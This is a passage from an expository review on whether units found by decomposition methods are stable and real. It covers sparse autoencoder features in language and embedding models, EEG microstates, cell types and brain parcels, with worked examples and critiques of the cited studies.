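*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), by the same researchers, forces the product of each SAE feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. With this constraint, runs with different seeds agreed better from early in training, and reconstruction also improved. This agreement is more convincing than agreement between runs that share a start, but part of it may still come from the constraint, which rules out some dictionaries that could have fitted the data.

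### The same people on another day

Microstate researchers repeat their analysis on new recordings, which differ in more ways than two training runs do. In *On the Reliability of the EEG Microstate Approach*, Kleinert, Koenig and colleagues (2023) recorded more than 500 people at rest on two days, on average about two months apart. Each day they made one recording before a series of tests and one after, using 64 electrodes on the first day and a different system with 30 electrodes on the second.

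Maps of the same type were almost unchanged across days, recordings and two clustering algorithms, with average correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. Each map is an average over hundreds of people, so these correlations show that the group's maps are reproducible, but not that each person has them.

Kleinert and colleagues measured the reliability of durations and other statistics with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. If people's average durations differ with a standard deviation of 8 milliseconds, and each person's results vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds, the intraclass correlation is 64/(64 + 16), or 0.8. Reliability was good to excellent within a day and mostly moderate to good between days for durations, frequencies of occurrence and the share of time in each state.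 These statistics remained reliable even in people who came back more than six months later.

The probabilities of moving from one state to another were much less reliable. In the analysis by length of interval, 329 of 400 intraclass correlations for transitions were below 0.5, which counts as poor. This is some evidence against the idea that the brain moves through a characteristic sequence of states, but the recordings may have been too short to show one. They contained roughly 1,500 to 2,400 changes of state, spread over 20 kinds of transition, so each kind occurred only about 100 times on average. A count of that size varies by about 10% by chance.

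Kleinert and colleagues tried four, five, six and seven maps, and kept five because those were the most consistent across their conditions. This makes the agreement between maps look somewhat better than it should, although the choice is less arbitrary because other studies had also arrived at these five. The results for durations are also disputed. Kleinert and colleagues cite another study, of 188 people over about a week, that used different software and found mostly poor reliability.

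Microstate durations could be reliable even if the brain does not switch between states. Signals from a linear process reproduced most of the usual microstate statistics, so if a person's brain rhythms change little from month to month, the durations should change little too. Psychiatrists could still use the durations to mark lasting differences between patients.

Comparing maps across laboratories is harder. Researchers usually labelled each map by eye, after the published map it most resembled, so two laboratories could both report map C when their maps differed considerably. Koenig, Diezig and colleagues (*EEG-Meta-Microstates*, 2023) collected the maps from 40 studies and calculated the similarity of every pair. The maps were very similar overall, but Koenig and colleagues warn that maps with the same label can differ enough to reflect only partly overlapping brain states.

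A correlation of 0.7 is also much less impressive for scalp maps than for SAE features. The skull blurs the brain's electrical field, so all maps are smooth, and even different types can look alike. In one of Kleinert and colleagues' recordings, one algorithm's C′ map had a correlation of 0.70 with the other algorithm's C′ map but 0.83 with the other algorithm's C map.

Researchers can test whether brain parcels are stable by scanning one person many times. The psychologist Russell Poldrack was scanned repeatedly for more than a year, and the scans gave a reproducible parcellation of his cortex. But stable estimates of the connections between parcels required considerably more data than studies usually collect from one person. For this kind of test, researchers have to fit the parcels separately to different groups of sessions, because a model like Kong and colleagues' assumes that the borders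 stay fixed across sessions. Scanning one person also can't show whether other people have the same parcels.

### A match in another brain

Biologists studying fruit flies now define a cell type partly by whether it recurs in a second animal. They had two connectomes, maps of neurons and their connections reconstructed from electron microscope images. The earlier one, the hemibrain, covers part of one fly's brain, and researchers had proposed cell types from it. The later one, FlyWire, covers another fly's whole brain and contains 139,255 neurons.

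Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, looked for the hemibrain types in FlyWire. They found counterparts with a similar shape for nearly all the individual neurons, but they could not reliably find about a third of the types, because the borders between those groups of neurons did not reappear in FlyWire.

Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed defining a cell type as a group of cells that each resemble cells in another fly's brain more closely than they resemble any other cell in their own. Suppose an analyst divides six similar neurons in one fly into two groups of three. If the division reflects two types, each group should have its own close counterparts in the second fly. If it reflects accidental differences between the six cells, neurons from the second fly will not correspond to the two groups, and the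 analyst should merge the groups.

This is a stronger check than running a clustering algorithm again on the same cells. The two brains developed separately, so a type that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of one fly's development or of one reconstruction. The atlas built with this definition contains 8,453 types, of which 3,643 had already been proposed for the hemibrain. Because the definition requires a match, matches between these two flies are no longer evidence for the types. A third fly would provide an independent test.

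The fly types are based on the shapes and connections of neurons, not on gene expression, and nervous systems vary less between individual flies than between individual mammals. The same rule might leave fewer types in the human cortex, even if the types are real, because matching cells in two people could differ more than cells of neighbouring types in one person.

### Why stability is not enough

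Repeating an analysis reveals only the errors that change between repetitions, so it can't detect errors caused by something the repetitions share. The table shows what typically stays the same.

| What the analyst changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|
| The seed of an SAE | The activations, their order, the SAE's design and its sparsity |
| The day of a recording | The person's anatomy, the steps of the analysis and often the equipment |
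| The person | The equipment and the steps of the analysis |
| The laboratory | The algorithm and often the number of units |

For example, Jordánek and colleagues found a vertical microstate map that was highly stable across subjects, but they also found it in a sphere of salt water. Recording a hundred more people in the same scanner would only have made the map look more reliable.

Clustering has the same problem, as the example of the line divided into quarters showed, yet analysts often choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable result. von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, explains why this often gives the true number, but the explanation assumes that the data consist of well-separated clusters and that the algorithm is suitably initialized. An analyst who does not yet know whether there are any clusters cannot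 assume that the first condition holds.

The most stable SAE design is not necessarily the most accurate. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, while a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features had 52% stable and 10% unstable. But the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. The L1 penalty also shrinks feature activations with every seed.

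TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable on GPT-2, with 52% of features stable in each. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, however, TopK recovered far more of the planted features than BatchTopK did. The comparison is rough because the data and settings differed, but stability alone would have given no reason to prefer TopK.

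## Changing the number of units

Analysts who repeat a decomposition usually keep the number of units fixed. In most methods they choose that number, so a unit found with every random seed and in every subject may still disappear when they increase the number by one.

### How analysts choose the number

Adding units never makes the best possible fit worse, so an analyst can't choose the number of units by taking the highest explained variance. Analysts often plot explained variance against the number of units and look for an elbow, the point after which extra units add little. But an elbow can appear in data without groups. When k-means divides points spread evenly between 0 and 1 into K parts, it explains 1 − 1/K² of the variance, which is 75% for two parts, 89% for three, 94% for four and 96% for five. The gains shrink quickly after two or three parts, although the data have no gaps.

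Microstate researchers often use the Krzanowski-Lai criterion, which corrects for this. In its original form it is

DIFF(K) = (K−1)^(2/p) W(K−1) − K^(2/p) W(K)

KL(K) = | DIFF(K) / DIFF(K+1) |

Here W(K) is the average squared distance between the points and their centres, and p is the number of dimensions. If points fill a space evenly, W(K) falls roughly in proportion to K^(−2/p), and the factor K^(2/p) cancels this fall. On the line, W(K) is 1/(12K²), so K²W(K) is 1/12 for every K, every DIFF is zero, and the criterion correctly selects no number. In a real sample, however, the DIFFs would be small random numbers, and the ratio of two such numbers can be large for any K. An analyst who takes the K with the highest ratio will therefore always get an answer, and it can't be K = 1, because calculating DIFF(1) would require a value for zero clusters.

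The other usual measure, the cross-validation criterion, multiplies the unexplained variance by ((C−1)/(C−1−K))², where C is the number of electrodes and K is the number of maps. The best number of maps is the one that gives the lowest result, so it depends partly on the number of electrodes. With 28 electrodes, a fifth map has to reduce the unexplained variance by 8.5% to be worth adding, but with 52 electrodes, 4.2% is enough.

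Two recent studies chose different numbers of maps. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Resting-state EEG microstate dynamics reflect individual differences in tactile angle discriminability*, tried two to eight maps on 28-electrode recordings from 81 healthy people. Both criteria had an elbow at five maps, which explained 78% of the variance. Nan, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Band EEG Microstate Dynamics as Promising Candidate Markers of Central Vertigo Severity*, tried two to ten maps on 52-electrode recordings from stroke patients and healthy people, and chose four using explained variance and cross-validation. They also analysed each frequency band separately. Given these differences, the two results don't contradict each other, but the number of maps affects what the researchers can report. Wang and colleagues found that people in whom map A occurred more often had a finer sense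 of touch. If they had used four maps, every moment labelled E would have received another label, possibly A. Repeating the analysis with four and six maps would show whether the association depends on the number chosen.

Researchers who study cell types set the number of types indirectly, through the resolution of the clustering and the rule for merging clusters. If the rule uses p-values, the number of types also depends on how many cells they have. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the expression of one gene gives a t-statistic of about 2 with 100 cells in each cluster and about 21 with 10,000, so the same rule could merge the two clusters in a small study and keep them apart in a large one. A rule that also requires a minimum size of difference is less sensitive to the number of cells.

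Researchers often fix a round number of brain parcels in advance, such as the 400 in Kong and colleagues' map. For SAEs, the analyst sets both the width of the dictionary and the number of features active at once. *Med-SegLens* (2026) studied a model that outlines structures in medical images, and compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The features were broad in the smallest dictionary and fragmented in the largest, where many were also dead. The researchers chose the 16-fold dictionary as the best compromise. This is a reasonable way to get a usable dictionary, but it doesn't estimate how many concepts the model has.

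### Why the counts keep growing

In 2016, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute found 49 cell types among about 1,700 cells from the mouse's primary visual cortex. Two years later, with about 24,000 cells from that area and a motor area, they found the 133 types that Mukamel and Ngai cite. By 2023, Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the same institute had sorted about four million cells from the whole mouse brain into 5,322 clusters.

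Part of this growth came from sampling more of the brain. Most of the excitatory types in the 2018 study occurred in only one of the two areas, so each new area is likely to add some. Finding more types this way is no reason to doubt that they are real. But nearly all the inhibitory types occurred in both areas, and their number still rose from 23 to 61. The second area can explain little of that increase, so most of it must come from dividing the same population more finely, which more cells and newer methods made possible.

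In the whole-brain atlas, finer division alone increases the number of units more than 150-fold. Yao and colleagues arranged the same cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. To separate the effect of finer division from that of wider sampling in a new study, an analyst can keep the merging rule fixed and count the clusters in one region as the number of cells increases. If the count levels off there but rises when other regions are included, the additional clusters come from wider sampling.

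In brain imaging, wider sampling explains almost none of the variation in the number of units, because every parcellation covers the same cortex. Thomas Yeo and colleagues (2011) divided the cortex into 7 networks and also into 17, while other maps have hundreds of parcels. A network can join distant patches of cortex, whereas a parcel usually stays in one place, so a map of 7 networks and a map of 400 parcels can both be right. But choosing between 7 and 17 networks, or between 300 and 400 parcels, does mean choosing a granularity.

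Microstate studies also all record from the scalp. Most report four to six maps, though some use seven or more. Some extra maps may come from new recording conditions, as the vertical map from the MRI scanner did, but most of the variation comes from dividing similar data more finely.

### Whether the coarse units survive

A disagreement about the number of units matters less if raising the number keeps the coarse units, or divides each neatly into smaller ones, than if it moves every border. On the evenly filled line, going from four parts to five moves the inner borders from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so none of the quarters remains. If the points lie in four narrow clumps instead, k-means with five centres cuts one clump in half and leaves the other three whole. The fifth unit is artificial in both cases, but how the other four change shows whether the points were clumped.

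The test can mislead if the analyst only doubles the number of units. Going from four parts to eight splits each quarter of the line in half and keeps all the old borders, even though the line contains no groups. Neat splitting also isn't evidence when the method guarantees it. Building a tree of clusters does guarantee it, so the four levels of the mouse atlas can't count as four independent confirmations. The test needs separate runs with several numbers of units, including some that aren't multiples of each other.

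In Kleinert and colleagues' study of microstates, maps C and C′ overlap. This suggests that the fifth map comes from splitting an existing one, and that the border between C and C′ is less secure than the borders around A, B and D.

### Stitching dictionaries together

SAE researchers have developed the test furthest, because they can train dictionaries of very different sizes on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives canonical features, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, so by that measure there was no obvious size at which to stop.

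They then moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum, so adding a feature from another SAE adds one more term. The reconstruction error falls if the new feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, but it usually rises if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the sum then contains it twice.

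Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's features by their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, adding features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they called these novel. Adding features above 0.7 tended to increase it, so they instead used these to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. By adding the novel features and then swapping in the others in groups, they could turn the 768-feature SAE step by step into one with 12,288 features. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

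The smallest SAE was missing some concepts altogether. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest with a cosine similarity above 0.7. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Ordinary differences between runs can't explain why so many features had no match, because 94% of features had one when the SAEs compared were the same size.

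The swapped features complicated the usual account, in which a broad feature splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Some features in the larger SAE were close to several features in the smaller one, as though the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary even though it contains no new information.

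The threshold that separates novel from swapped features depends on the model. The researchers had to lower it to 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for its Gemma 2 models. The threshold predicts only the usual effect of adding a feature, so some features will be in the wrong group.

### Autoencoders trained on features

Leask and colleagues tested whether large dictionaries contain combinations of simpler features by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-features. For example, it represented a feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

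The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the features' directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. This baseline is easy to beat, however, because if many features cluster around a common direction, a meta-feature at the centre of the cluster will explain much of each one without being a component of any. The remaining 45% also matters, since it may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

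A language model then read descriptions of the meta-features in a decomposition and chose the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a general connection with science would often be enough to identify Einstein. The result supports the claim that the meta-features are relevant to the original feature, but including Planck and Heisenberg among the options would better test whether the meta-features together capture it.

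The best evidence that large SAEs combine smaller features is that the meta-features closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which had 3,072 features and was trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

This doesn't make the smaller features the basic ones. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an account of the same method, doesn't claim to have found the true atoms, and the researchers say they wouldn't be surprised if meta-features were about as atomic as features of an ordinary SAE of the same width. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing one for the task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a concept with a single feature varied between datasets.

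### Splitting and absorption

When a broad feature splits, its parts may still be easy to use. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants to detect an initial L in either case can combine the two.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S but inactive on "short", although the language model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a component along "starts with S" about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter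 information. When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. If they first took out the "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the parent feature "starts with S" is present whenever its child "short" is. Let p and c be their strengths and **a** and **b** their directions. For any number t,

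p**a** + c**b** = (p + tc)**a** + c(**b** − t**a**)

because the two terms containing tc**a** cancel. The SAE can therefore move weight between parent and child without changing the reconstruction. The table shows what happens on "short" when p and c are both 1 and the directions are at right angles. The last column gives the L1 penalty as a multiple of its coefficient.

| t | Parent's strength | Child's direction | Active features | L1 penalty |
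|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | **b** − **a** | 2 | 3.41 |
| 0 | 1 | **b** | 2 | 2 |
| −½ | ½ | **b** + ½**a** | 2 | 1.62 |
| −1 | 0 | **b** + **a** | 1 | 1.41 |

The last row shows absorption, in which the parent feature does not activate on "short" but still activates normally on other words beginning with S. Training favours this arrangement because it has the lowest penalty and the fewest active features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as ordinary splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "everything else".

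Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with four planted features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and left the other two unchanged. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the parent doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly activates in its place.

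In the row for t = −½, the parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call this milder case soft absorption in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They test for it by checking whether a parent's activation rises and falls with its strongest child's. To test for the hard form, they measure how often the parent is active when a child is. In SAEs trained on images, both forms damaged the hierarchies that the features would otherwise have formed.

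A feature could mislead someone auditing a model for deception if it activates on most examples of deception but not on one kind of lie, which a narrower feature has absorbed. Looking at the examples that activate the feature will not reveal this gap, so the auditor has to collect examples of deception independently and check which ones do not activate it.

### Setting the wrong sparsity

Absorption lets an SAE use fewer active features, so the number of features it may use at once affects its units as much as its dictionary size does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted 50 correlated features in artificial data, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE allowed 11 active features recovered all 50. One allowed 18 still recovered many, but when the limit was 5, every feature the SAE learned was a mixture of planted features.

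Minimising the reconstruction error encourages this mixing. Suppose two features at right angles, each of strength 1, appear together in half of the inputs, each appears alone in a tenth, and neither appears in the rest. If only one feature may be active, the correct dictionary has an error of 1 when both are present, and an average error of 0.5. Tilting each direction 30 degrees towards the other reduces the error on the pairs to 0.13 but raises it from 0 to 0.25 when either appears alone. The average error falls to 0.12, so the wrong dictionary reconstructs the data better.

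Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the same effect in their 50-feature data. With a limit of five active features, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. They also proved that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Researchers who compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity could therefore reject a perfect one.

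They propose choosing the sparsity at which the features' directions are closest to right angles on average, since features that are mixtures share components and therefore point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this method gave the correct value of 11. In Gemma 2 2B, it agreed with the sparsity at which single features best detected known concepts. By this standard, most SAEs in common use have too few active features.

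Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 SAE had a dictionary 128 times as large as their smallest, but it had only 44 active features on average, while the smallest had 35. If 44 was too few, some of the combinations they found may have come from the sparsity rather than the dictionary size.

### The case for atomic features

The most developed argument that SAEs find real units is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In it, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that features only seem to change with dictionary size because small dictionaries contain the most common true features and larger ones add rarer ones. (Peng also led the paper that defends SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts.)

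Peng and colleagues' theory starts from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that a model represents each input as a sum of at most K feature directions from a fixed list of M, with positive strengths. They also assume that the directions are different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out, so two different sets of K active features can't produce the same activation. They call the features on the fixed list atoms.

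They prove three theorems, which they checked with the proof-checking language Lean. The first is that the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one, provided the inputs include every combination of K atoms with sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly can use fewer active features, and one with fewer entries must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

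The nine coloured shapes, which describe a blue square with one feature instead of two, are a counterexample to this only if blue and square always have the same relative strength. If blueness and squareness vary separately, no single direction can reproduce every blue square, and the combined dictionary fails. Leask and colleagues' example and the theorem therefore make different assumptions about whether the strengths of the model's concepts vary independently. Independent variation also limits absorption. Moving weight from parent to child requires a negative t that never takes p + tc below zero, and no such t exists if the parent is sometimes very weak compared with the child. The assumption of independence is doubtful for spelling, because a model may represent "short" and "starts with S" in nearly the same proportion every time.

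The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms. If such a dictionary has the right sparsity and reconstructs the data nearly as well as possible for its size, it approximately recovers every atom that is common enough. For a dictionary with m entries, an atom is common enough if its frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than this minimum.

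The third theorem extends the principle to parents and children. It guarantees features that are active on the same inputs as each parent and each child, but their directions may differ because a positive t can still change the child's direction.

### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts and raised the number of active features from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

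The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. When the researchers compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%. For Gemini, they also trained some SAEs with a second seed, which shows how many features match when the size stays the same.

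| Gemini dictionary | Matched with another seed at the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 features, changing the dictionary's size loses only slightly more feature matches than changing the seed. The comparison slightly favours larger dictionaries because they offer more candidates for a match, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that features simply become narrower as the dictionary grows. Features that were active more often were more likely to persist in the larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

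The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common to both. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis (PCA). But only two of the ten pairs had no texts in common, and one of the five training sets contained all the others, so the highest match rates may partly reflect shared data. PCA is also a weak baseline, because it requires its directions to be at right angles, and when two components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can greatly change their directions.

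The third prediction is that a large enough SAE will have features for both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. On average, single features identified the categories best in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features, at every level of all three hierarchies. For some letters, the parent feature disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best Gemini feature for "starts with a" was active.

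| Dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The researchers' explanation can be illustrated with a parent concept, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog". If the SAE has only one feature available for pets, it learns a blend that is active on both animals. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature covers all pets. With three, it can have one for each concept. But every cat then needs two active features, "pet" and "cat", so a strict limit on active features can prevent this solution however large the dictionary is.

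The limit seems to have been the main cause, because the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active features as well. The lost parents are therefore better evidence of harm from excessive sparsity than of a special effect of dictionary size. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a related pattern in experiments where the true features are known. It tested whether an SAE uses the same features for a combined input as for its parts. Agreement was worst at intermediate widths and recovered at larger ones.

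### What the theory leaves open

All these results come from embedding models, but most disputes about SAE features concern the internal activations of language models, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test. An embedding has to summarise a whole text for search, which may produce more clearly separated topics than predicting the next word does.

The percentages also depend on the generous threshold of 0.7. Activations gave similar results, so it is unlikely that most matches are accidental, but a match does not establish the theory's claim that both dictionaries have found the same atom. The researchers also found about 11,000 features with closely matching activations in the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs. That is impressive for two separately trained models, but it is only about 8% of each dictionary.

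The theory assumes that sparse atoms exist and predicts what SAEs should find if they do. Confirming the prediction supports the assumption only if data without atoms would give a different result. The researchers compared the SAEs with PCA and k-means on the same data, which doesn't test this. A stronger control would be to train the same SAEs on artificial activations that have the same correlations as the real ones but no sparse components, and count how many features persist. Another useful test would be to train a meta-SAE on the 131,072-feature dictionary. If that dictionary's features are closer to atoms, they should be harder to break down than those of a dictionary in which too few features are active at once.

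Even if the theory is right, it doesn't yet give the number of units. The count of persistent Gemini features rose from 303 in the smallest dictionary to 15,881 in the one with 32,768 features, with no sign of a limit, and nobody knows how many atoms there are. The recovery principle also doesn't guarantee that rare atoms will be found.

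## Telling separate units from slices of a continuum

A unit that survives changes in the seed, the subject and the number of units may still have no gap around it. Points spread evenly round a circle have no gaps anywhere, but k-means will divide them into k equal arcs. If the circle has a radius of 1, the centre of each arc lies inside it, at a distance from the middle of

r = sin(π/k) / (π/k)

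and the centres together explain a share r² of the variance. Three groups explain 68%, four explain 81% and seven explain 93%. Explained variance is high whenever most points lie near a centre, which doesn't require empty space between the groups, so it cannot show that units are discrete.

The 81% is not comparable to the similar figures for microstates, which *EEG Microstates in Altered States of Consciousness* puts at 70–80% for a few maps, because microstate clustering ignores the sign of a map and rescales it to the strength of each moment. By that measure, four maps would explain 95% of the variance on a circle. Real scalp maps vary in more than two dimensions, which lowers the figure. If maps were spread evenly over a sphere, four prototypes along the diagonals of a cube would explain 76%. Real EEG maps are not spread this evenly, but the example shows that four maps can reach the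 published range without any gaps in the data.

### Four tests for gaps

The most direct test is to project the points of two neighbouring groups onto the line joining their centres and plot how many fall at each position. Separate groups should give two peaks with a dip between them.

Curved data can produce a false dip in density. When k-means cuts the evenly filled circle into four arcs, and the points in two neighbouring arcs are projected onto the line joining the arcs' centres, the density is 23% lower at the border than at the centres. This happens because the circle runs parallel to the line at the border and bends away from it further out. The analyst can avoid this by measuring density along the curve, or by running the same test on data simulated from a continuous model.

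A second test compares how well each point fits its best and second-best units. *METER* (2026), a method for studying changes of microstate, measures confidence in a label by the margin between the two highest squared correlations. Suppose four maps are 45 degrees apart on a circle, with sign ignored. A moment that matches one map exactly has a margin of 0.5, and a moment on the border between two maps has a margin of zero. If moments are spread evenly around the circle, 18% of them have margins below 0.1. If every moment lies within 5 degrees of a map, all margins are above 0.4. The analyst also has to allow for similarity between maps, which reduces the margin. When two maps have a correlation of 0.9, a perfect match to one of them has a margin of only 0.19.

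For recordings over time, the analyst can measure how fast the signal changes. If the system jumps between states, the signal should change slowly within a state and quickly at each transition. If the signal changes at the same speed across a border between states as it does elsewhere, the analyst probably imposed that border.

The fourth test compares how well a discrete and a continuous model predict data that were not used to fit either one. Suppose two genes both rise steadily from 0 to 1 along a gradient, and an analyst divides the cells into four types. A model of four types predicts the second gene from the first with a typical error of 0.07, because it predicts the type's average for every cell of that type. Without noise, a model of the gradient makes no error. If the cells instead form four types with only random variation within each, a cell with more of the first gene than its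 type's average is no more likely to have extra of the second, and the discrete model predicts better.

This comparison has to account for the number of types. Forty types would reduce the error on the gradient to 0.007, which nobody could distinguish from zero with noisy measurements. A discrete model that needs more and more types as the data improve is probably approximating a continuum.

### Whether scalp maps jump

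The neuroscientist Dietrich Lehmann based the idea of microstates on his observation that the scalp map stays stable for around 100 milliseconds and then switches rapidly to another stable map. In 1990 he suggested that these stable periods were the "atoms of thought".

In *EEG microstates as a continuous phenomenon*, Mishra, Englitz and Cohen (2020) tested whether microstates are separate units by treating each microstate map as a direction in the space of electrode voltages. They found that distances within a microstate largely overlapped with distances across microstates. When the field was in the weakest 15% of its range, individual moments were often equally far from several maps. The speed at which the signal moved through this space also suggested gradual transitions. They concluded that microstates are better understood as continuous in both space and time.

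Researchers cluster maps at peaks of global field power (GFP) because the maps are clearest there, and one could argue that weak moments are mostly noise. Mishra and colleagues found that the microstates were easier to separate when the field was strong, but the separation was still rather weak. Some GFP peaks also occurred when the field was weak overall, so clustering the peaks does not exclude the ambiguous moments.

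Smoothly varying sources could also produce the stability that Lehmann saw around strong moments. Suppose two groups of neurons oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, and produce unrelated scalp maps, one five times as strong as the other. When the strong group is at its peak, the combined map hardly changes. When that group passes through zero, only the weak group's field remains, and the map changes 25 times as fast as at the peak. An observer would see a stable map, a rapid change and then the first map again with its sign reversed, although both groups vary smoothly throughout. Phase-randomised recordings contain the same effect, so a test based on how fast EEG maps change needs surrogate data for comparison.

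*Frequency Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Wakefulness and NREM Sleep* found that, in recordings at rest, a 10 Hz rhythm was associated with microstates that recurred at twice that frequency. The example of the two groups predicts this, because its map returns every half-cycle. Discrete states that follow the rhythm would also recur at that rate, so the finding doesn't decide between the two accounts, though it does suggest that the rhythm sets much of the timing.

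In *EEG microstate syntax analysis*, a 2025 review of research on the order in which microstates occur, Haydock, Kadir and colleagues recommend checking microstate models against models of the continuous signal. They point out that the map differs somewhat at every GFP peak, and that the usual labels discard these differences. Smoothing can make this worse, because relabelling a short run changes the sequence and reduces the variance the sequence explains. *METER* makes the same point about its own smoothing, which determines which label changes count as jumps.

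Haydock and colleagues suggest treating the maps as attractors, points the signal tends to move towards. A microstate's duration would then be how long the signal stays under the influence of one attractor. The signal could move gradually while the maps remained special. But closeness to a map is not evidence of attraction, because a point travelling steadily round a circle is always closest to one of the four centres. The analyst would have to show that the signal slows down near a map, or tends to return after moving away, more than it does in surrogate data.

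Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Aware Framework for EEG Microstate Analysis*, tested how much information the labels lose. At each GFP peak, they calculated the correlation eₖ with each map, ignored its sign, and converted the correlations into shares:

pₖ = eₖᵍ / Σⱼ eⱼᵍ

The higher the setting g, the closer the shares come to a single label. With correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the first map's share is 40% when g is 1 and 79% when g is 10. Wu and colleagues measured how long a map's share stayed above a threshold, rather than how long a label lasted. In their main analysis, the threshold was the map's median share for that person.

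They used four sets of recordings and eight ways of finding states. In all 32 combinations, graded duration was more strongly associated with Alzheimer's disease or age than the usual duration. In the larger set of patients, with four k-means maps, the difference between patients and healthy people was 0.49 standard deviations with the usual duration and 0.66 with the graded one. Graded measures improved classifiers' accuracy on people outside the training data by 0.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

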